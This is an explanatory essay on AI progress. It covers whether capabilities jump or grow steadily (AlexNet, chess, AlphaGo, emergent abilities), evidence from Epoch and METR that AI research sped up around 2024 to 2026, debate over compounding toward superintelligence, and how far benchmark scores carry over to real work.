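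Chemistry is one of Kuhn's main examples. Chemists used to explain burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, although some metals gained weight when heated in air. Lavoisier's oxygen theory explained the gain. Chemists came to rely more on careful weighing, and for a long time they went without the older theory's explanation of why metals resemble one another.

Some of this fits AI well. AlexNet was a model achievement, and almost every ImageNet team had copied its approach within two years. Standards of evidence changed too. The defeated chess researchers complained that people did not play by brute-force search, an objection that matters only if a program is supposed to explain thinking as well as win. AI also lost something, as chemistry had. The program that concluded that Lassie is furry could list every fact it had used, but researchers cannot trace most of a language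 model's answers that way.

Other parts of Kuhn's account fit badly. Kuhn thought supporters of rival paradigms partly talk past each other because they use different standards and give words different meanings. AI researchers from different schools can enter the same contest, and Case and Danger put a symbolic program and a neural one into a single entry. Mathematicians use Lean to check a neural network's proof, whereas a chemist could not have used phlogiston to check a calculation about oxygen. It is also hard to find a crisis. Sutton describes deep learning in speech recognition as the latest step in a "consistent direction" that began with statistical methods in the 1970s.

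People in AI often use the word "paradigm" loosely. ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning models a "new paradigm" about a year after their release. These models were an important new method, but their developers kept the transformer, the pre-training and most of the benchmarks.

Kuhn's account of young sciences may fit AI better. He wrote that before a field has its first paradigm, several schools compete, each starting from its own foundations, until one achievement attracts most of the next generation. AI in 2015 looked much like that. The main objection is that symbolic AI had dominated the field for decades, so it could be called an earlier paradigm. But it never drew in the neural and evolutionary researchers, who kept their own methods.

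## Did abilities jump, or grow steadily?

A field can change its methods without its systems suddenly becoming more capable, so the history of the schools doesn't show whether abilities jumped. Answering that requires a record of how fast an ability was improving beforehand. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, developed a way to compare such records and tried it on subjects from pyramids to chess programs.

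### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best machine of some kind reached 600 units five years ago, and the record had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the machine is 95 years early.

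The researchers examined 38 trends, and 20 of them contained at least one jump that put progress ten years or more ahead of its trend. In many cases the earlier record was so patchy that the jump might not be real. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally. Some famous breakthroughs did not produce a ten-year jump. Penicillin, for example, did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of its trend.

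The answer can depend heavily on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it was around 400 years ahead of the trend. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along an accelerating curve, which puts the *Great Eastern* only 11 to 13 years ahead.

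Counting in years also makes the threshold very hard to reach in a fast-moving field. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explosives took about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and nuclear weapons then multiplied the figure by more than 2,000. That put them thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend. The compute used to train AI systems has grown fourfold every year since about 2010, so a 2,000-fold leap in training compute would equal less than six years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

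### AlexNet and chess

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest represented less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, on every scale it tried. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% to 25.8%, and then to 16.4% with AlexNet. The simplest scale is the error rate itself, but using it assumes that going from 50% to 49% is as hard as going from 2% to 1%. The logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate avoid this assumption.

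| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

In the first row, the gain of 9.4 points equals about four years of progress at 2.4 points a year. Only one year had passed, so the result was about three years ahead of that rate.

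All three results depend on a single year's improvement, because the contest had run only twice before. If the 2011 winner had got 24% wrong instead of 25.8%, the first row would give less than one year. The later contests are more informative. The error rate fell by 9% the year before AlexNet, by 36% in AlexNet's year, and by 29%, 43% and 46% in the next three. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single leap. Grace describes the same pattern in superconductors, where a new family of materials raised the rate of progress for years.

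Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs by playing them against one another since 1984, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress up to 2018. The largest equaled four years, in 2008, when a strong new program appeared and the association also moved some programs to faster computers. If much of the progress came from hardware, we would expect it to be steady, since AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* estimates that each doubling of computing power adds only 30 to 60 rating points. But the association tests programs on standard computers, so its list would not show a jump that depended on special machines, such as Deep Blue or the Google chips that ran AlphaZero.

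### The dispute over AlphaGo

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, saw AlphaGo's defeat of Fan Hui as at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. In a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky added that the program contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI. If a few new ideas can produce a large jump in ability, AI's abilities may jump even while its techniques improve steadily.

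Christiano replied that the effort put into Go had jumped. Individual programmers and small teams had set the earlier records, and a large laboratory can make quick gains on a problem that has received little funding. On this view, such leaps should become rarer as companies invest heavily in AI, because no single team can easily outspend the rest.

Christiano also estimated the size of the jump. Go programs had been gaining roughly one handicap stone a year, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was close to that trend, at four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years early. Christiano attributed at least two of those years to better hardware during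 play, and suspected that ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences among the strongest programs. He first suggested five or six years, then settled on about ten, which is AI Impacts' threshold.

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go, because someone could pick a measure in hindsight that made the progress look predictable. Christiano answered that the chart showing a gain of one stone a year dated from before AlphaGo.

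AlphaGo's rating depended heavily on hardware. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) notes that the smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, had a rating of about 2,200, only slightly above the best earlier programs. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips and had a rating well above 3,000. At 200 points a year, that gap of at least 800 points equals four or more years of progress, and it separated amateur from professional strength. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while a rival effort at Facebook had one or two.

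Forecasts based on the earlier trend also disagreed. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated it and predicted superhuman play in four years. Progress then slowed, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs gaining one amateur rank a year might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, which Brundage notes was only one year off Yamashita's forecast, and which was about eight years earlier than Bostrom's.

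Judged by their ratings, the AlphaGo programs as a group were probably several years ahead of the trend, though the first may not have been ahead at all on equal hardware. Extra spending explains some of the jump, but ability still jumped. The spending matters more for predicting the next jump, because anyone who expects one has to explain where a sudden increase in resources would come from, or why a small idea would be enough without it.

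### Abilities that appear as models grow

With language models, researchers can plot ability against the size of the model instead of the year. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it. One of its examples is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, as did versions many times larger, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this rise.

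Such results have misled experts about what a new ability requires. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full-sized GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it was given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, which has the same general design and 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, later beat chance on the same test.

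Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the scoring. When one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, a model's score follows the same rule as an agent's chance of finishing a long task:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

Here $p$ is the chance of getting each part right and $L$ is the number of parts. For a task with ten steps, the formula gives:

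| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

When a task requires ten correct steps, raising accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the number of correct steps by less than a fifth but the share of completed tasks more than fivefold. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with 0.50 accuracy per step completes about one task in a thousand, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 tasks and appear to lack the ability.

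Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The models seemed to acquire these skills suddenly when the researchers scored whether the entire answer was right, but improved smoothly with size when they counted how many tokens were wrong in the same answers. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance.

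They also looked at abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the cases appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. A model that raises the right option from 10% to 34% gets no credit if another option is at 35%, but gets full credit if it raises the right option to 36%. The researchers were able to rescore the LaMDA models' answers using the probabilities themselves, and the abilities no longer appeared suddenly.

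In a last test, the researchers deliberately made an ability look "emergent". Image classifiers improve smoothly with size, but their improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for labelling every picture in a group correctly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at each step, which is not true of real models, though its predicted curves resembled the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the reported cases of emergent abilities may well have been products of the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible.

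### When the whole answer has to be right

Wei defended the original scoring in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that 37 is not much use even though it is close. Wei thought a smoother measure would be valuable if it helped predict when models would start giving exact answers, but had not seen good evidence that it could. Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem in 2022. They found that the error on the correct text often fell in small models while test scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise.

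Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. When models transliterated words from a phonetic alphabet, even the curve for the smooth error measure bent sharply at a certain model size. On some other tasks, scores fell as models grew and then shot up. All-or-nothing scoring cannot easily explain the fall, because the chance of getting a whole answer right rises whenever the chance of getting each part right does. Writing out intermediate steps likewise made small models worse at some problems and large models better.

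A model's structure can impose a real threshold too. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing the scoring rule would not give a model with too few layers the ability. It is much less clear how many everyday skills work this way. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine (2024) that "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage", and *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still presents the question as contested.

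The scoring critique is convincing for arithmetic and much of BIG-Bench, but it doesn't cover every case. Even with the critique, developers still need to find the threshold to know whether their next model will be able to do something.

### Predicting the thresholds

Later research has made some progress on this, partly by predicting training loss from compute and then test scores from the loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work suggesting that abilities track loss more closely than the number of parameters, and that an ability often appears once the loss falls below a threshold. It also cites a correlation of about −0.95 between models' error on text and their scores, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. That correlation is very strong, but because it covers many tests, it does not show where the threshold lies for one new skill.

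*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes forecasts for individual tasks as still substantially noisier and less reliable than forecasts of the loss. One reason is that developers can raise scores a lot through training after pre-training, and a forecast based on pre-training compute will miss those gains.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of predicting when an ability will appear during a single training run. Across 80 runs, a warning signal occurred after about 84% of the training steps the ability took to emerge, so a signal at step 8,430 would give a forecast of roughly step 10,000. The researchers fixed their rule in advance and tested it on two kinds of run it had not been fitted to. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs of the first kind and 9 of 10 of the second.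 The rule can forecast a sudden change, but only late in the wait, and it does not show before training starts how large a model must be.

### Smooth inputs and sudden usefulness

An ability can improve steadily for years and still become useful all at once, as happened with flight. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, and their speed and range both grew gradually in the meantime. The first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner and put the record more than a century ahead of its trend.

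An agent that does ten-step jobs could follow the same course. Suppose a company can use it only if it completes at least half of its jobs, which takes an accuracy of about 93.3% per step. If accuracy starts at 80% and rises by one point a year, the agent becomes useful to the company only in the fourteenth year. The company's staff would then see a machine suddenly take over a job, even though its accuracy per step rose no faster that year than in any other.

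Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about which of these views matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Yudkowsky as accepting that progress may look gradual in hindsight to someone who knows what to plot, but denying that it has to look gradual by the measures people care about. Christiano can reply that a smooth measure still gives warning if someone is watching it.

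A claim that AI made a step change is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ability, the measure and the earlier trend. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had announced a few months before. Its average error on text was close to the curve set by smaller models, but its score on three-digit sums was far higher than their scores suggested. Users could suddenly do something new with GPT-3, even though its average error followed the earlier trend. The jump in arithmetic does not prove that the model had a new kind of mechanism, because the sums were marked so that only exactly correct answers counted.

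A sudden gain in usefulness can also be predictable. Grace argues that an observer in the 1950s could have foreseen that intercontinental missiles would sharply increase the speed of weapons delivery. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and a rocket must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the required range determined the size of the jump. With language models, researchers can often extrapolate the steady improvement, but they rarely know beforehand what level a particular task requires.

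## Has progress sped up since 2024?

METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but they mostly measure software work, and part of the speedup came from a change in METR's set of tasks. To find out whether AI progress sped up more widely, researchers need a measure that combines many tests, because a single benchmark rarely stays useful for years. The best models soon score too high for it to distinguish between them.

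### One scale for many benchmarks

Item response theory gets around this problem. Examiners developed it to compare students who had sat different tests. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, $a$, is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 has a 27% chance of getting it right, a model at 140 has a 50% chance, and a model at 150 has a 73% chance. With a discrimination of 0.3, the chances at 130 and 150 would be 5% and 95%.

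A program estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best reproduce all the recorded results. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose every question has a discrimination of 0.1. On an easy test, model A gets 27% and model B gets 73%, which puts B 20 points above A. On a hard test, B gets 27% and a newer model, C, gets 73%, which puts C 20 points above B and 40 above A. The formula also predicts that A would get about 5% on the hard test.

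The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's results on many benchmarks, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The data can't determine the index's unit or its zero. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, and so does adding 10 to every ability and difficulty. Epoch therefore sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

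Different reference scores would change every growth rate by the same factor, so they wouldn't affect whether progress sped up, but a different shape for the assumed curve could. For example, if models gain a steady 10 points a year on the current scale, then on a scale where each point above 140 counted as two, they would gain 10 points a year up to 140 and 20 a year afterwards.

### Four measures and eight curves

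Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which represents constant progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third used a single line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards, some gently. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

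A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even if the extra flexibility only captures noise. Epoch therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. It fitted the curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. The main conclusions held under all four ways Epoch prepared the data, one of which kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

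Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Across those three, the two unconnected lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting at a higher level than other models and then improving two to three times as fast. But several of the upward curves predicted about as well on each measure, so it is unclear whether progress moved once to a faster steady pace or is still getting faster. The curves for these two possibilities can be close over six months but differ enormously over five years.

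The timing suggests that reasoning models caused the speedup, but several things changed within the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models did more computation for each answer and wrote out their reasoning. Epoch's data cannot show how much each change contributed.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

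The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on both subjects, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch warns that its headline numbers may make the speed-up look more general than it is. WeirdML doesn't show whether the speed-up extends beyond these subjects, because it also tests programming.

Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks, but the industry's total can grow faster even when no company's growth speeds up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If one company earns $90 and triples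 its revenue each year while another earns $10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

### How large was the change?

Epoch has published two other estimates of how fast the best ECI score was rising:

| | One line with a bend | Two separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
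| Earlier or non-reasoning rate | about 8 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Later or reasoning rate | about 15 points a year | 14 points a year |

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the highest score at each date. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The rate after the bend was 1.85 times the rate before it, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch compared this fit only with a straight line, not with smooth exponential growth.

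For the other estimate, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the reasoning models that set records from September 2024 onwards. The earlier rate is lower here mainly because the data start with GPT-4, so they include the slow year after it but not the rapid climb before it. In the longer series, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year, and then by only 1.5 points over the next 13 months.

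Some of the speed-up since 2024 may be a recovery from an unusually slow year. The evidence is weak because the oldest models have few benchmark results. The 109 is an estimate for GLaM, a Google model, with a 90% interval of 89 to 116.

Fitting separate lines also allows for a jump between them, whereas a single line with a bend can only show a jump as a steeper slope. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the line for other models. At the slower rate, that is roughly nine months of progress, far below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for its historical comparisons. The difference in slope had a larger effect, because the line for reasoning models rose by about 14 points a year and the other by about 6, widening the gap by about 8 points each year.

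Progress among reasoning models looks fairly steady. The latest record in Epoch's data, Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026, is only half a point above the fitted line. A second speed-up in 2026 is therefore hard to see in the scores of public models alone.

An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the faster growth would end in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of their compute. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total training budget by 9% if it starts at 1% of that budget, but requires 5.5 times the total if it starts at half. METR's tests had not shown a slowdown by November 2026, when the time horizon was still growing about tenfold a year.

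### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a further speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models.

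METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

Some of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate therefore depends at least as much on the assumed distribution of task difficulty as on errors in the scores.

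Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The lower figure is more useful for judging the field as a whole, though an outsider interested in Anthropic's own research would prefer the company-specific data if the early scores are sound.

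Unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, its largest class of model, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models continued to improve faster than that. But a jump may still be part of the explanation. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's published points and found that their error bars are wide enough to also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one.

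### Did AI cause it?

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, for example, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

METR reached this judgement partly because it was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which meant that Anthropic's methods must have been improving faster. They may have done so because Anthropic had hired more people, which one researcher said was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help.

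The published evidence is not enough to derive the 80% figure from those interviews. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the text, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore have an independent judgement of the cause, but they can't reproduce the reasoning behind it.

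Measures of staff productivity are harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic also added eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Its paper *When AI builds itself* says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

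Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that an eightfold increase in code still implies that each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Even a correct estimate of researchers' output would not show how fast models are improving, because a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for chips, and it may fail.

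METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

### Google DeepMind's account

Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

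In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, nevertheless said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. Improvements tend to become harder to find, so AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Or the pace may have changed after the October report. Still, a steady index is better evidence of the size of any speed-up than a remark in an interview.

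Google's result also suggests that writing code faster does not necessarily speed up research. The two companies may have organised their work differently, or Anthropic may have had more room to improve, but neither has published enough data to tell.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Some researchers think that if the pace of progress doubled, it would soon increase much further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

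In this argument, progress comes from compute and methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the old pace, or 0.5 out of 1. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the pace to 2 requires methods to contribute 1.5, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work, $L$, and compute for experiments, $C$. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

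$$\text{rate of improvement in methods} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ unchanged, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because improvements are getting harder to find, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. It would be as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Cotra notes that the staff polls gave a similar figure.

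These steps magnify any error in the starting estimate. If the pace had risen by a factor of 1.4, as in METR's analysis of all developers, methods would contribute 0.9 instead of 0.5, so they would be improving 1.8 times as fast. That would take only about 3.2 times as much work, before any adjustment for difficulty. If the pace had doubled, the same calculation gives 9 times as much work.

Later in the post, Cotra writes that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically every mental task) within a year. This depends on the acceleration compounding, with better AI speeding up research, the research producing still better AI sooner, and no other limit slowing the cycle.

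A simplified example, which is not Cotra's own model, shows how much depends on the rate of compounding. Suppose AI is now progressing at twice the old pace, and the pace will double again after as much progress as used to take two years. At the current speed, that takes one year. What happens next depends on how much progress each further doubling requires:

| Progress needed for each further doubling | Time taken by successive doublings |
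|---|---|
| The same as before | 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, and so on |
| Twice as much each time | 1 year, 1 year, 1 year, and so on |
| Four times as much each time | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years, and so on |

In the first row, any number of doublings fits into two years, as in hyperbolic growth. In the last row, the acceleration soon fades. All three rows begin with the same doubled pace, so measuring that pace once cannot show which is right.

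The best support for compounding is that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this finding significant despite the report's limits. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Other extrapolations also give later dates. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

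Critics dispute both the starting point and the compounding. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that the model's high score might reflect an unusually large amount of compute, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR's later finding about training compute is evidence that this doesn't explain the whole speed-up, but it doesn't rule out a jump from one large model. The forecaster also warned that Anthropic might tune its models more to its internal benchmarks than to Epoch's, which would inflate its index scores.

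The estimates of researchers' productivity have also drawn skepticism. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. Cotra's tenfold figure, from seven months later, is a much larger claim, and informal polls are weak evidence for it.

Compounding may also be limited by resources. Experiments need chips, and dprkay points out that reinforcement learning may already take so large a share of training compute that the share can't double again. AI assistance is also expensive. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, researchers at the company who used AI more heavily had reached about $7,500 of use a day by August 2026, roughly double the level five weeks earlier. OpenAI's actual cost could be a tenth of that, but spending still could not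 double every five weeks for long.

New models should soon provide a better test than further argument about the starting point. If the acceleration compounds, Anthropic's index should bend upwards again within months. dprkay suspects this has already begun, with progress at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reaching twice the old rate only recently, but the published scores are too uncertain to confirm it. The index may also fail to show such a bend, because researchers build new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, which could make progress look steadier than it is.

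## Do higher scores carry over to real work?

Most measurements of how fast AI is improving, including Epoch's index and Anthropic's version of it, are based on benchmarks. A hospital or software company considering an AI system needs to know whether a higher score means the system will do better at real work.

### How a score can overstate ability

Developers train models on much of the web, where people post benchmark questions and answers. A model that has seen a question can repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar one, a problem called contamination. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that the worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points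 lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination explained only a small part of their scores.

When models may have seen a test's questions in training, the usual remedy is to test them on new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws of the previous three months, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

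A model can also use a shortcut, like the earlier program that detects snow instead of wolves. SNLI, a well-known language benchmark, tests whether a model can tell if a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), gave a simple program only the second sentence, which should have made the task impossible. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. The people who wrote the contradictions had often used words such as "nobody", and the program had learned to associate those words with contradiction.

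Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that are easy to mark. To test what this leaves out, METR gave 18 tasks from open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) reports that the model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as submitted. Problems included inadequate documentation, inadequate tests and code that was hard to maintain. In biology, Liu, Ho and colleagues object in *LifeSciBench* that most benchmarks use narrow questions about facts, whereas research is often ambiguous and needs several judgement calls.

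This last problem is the hardest to fix. Researchers can replace leaked questions and remove telltale words, but they can't easily include a task that nobody knows how to score. One alternative is to give models actual office work and have the staff judge it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI did this with six models, including the two with the highest scores on its own index, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

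### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems make a good test because there is no answer to leak, although a problem can still be listed as open after someone has solved it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, some of these had been solved years earlier, and the solutions had only been rediscovered.

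In 2026, AI went far beyond rediscovering known results. In June, the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second round of the First Proof test, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

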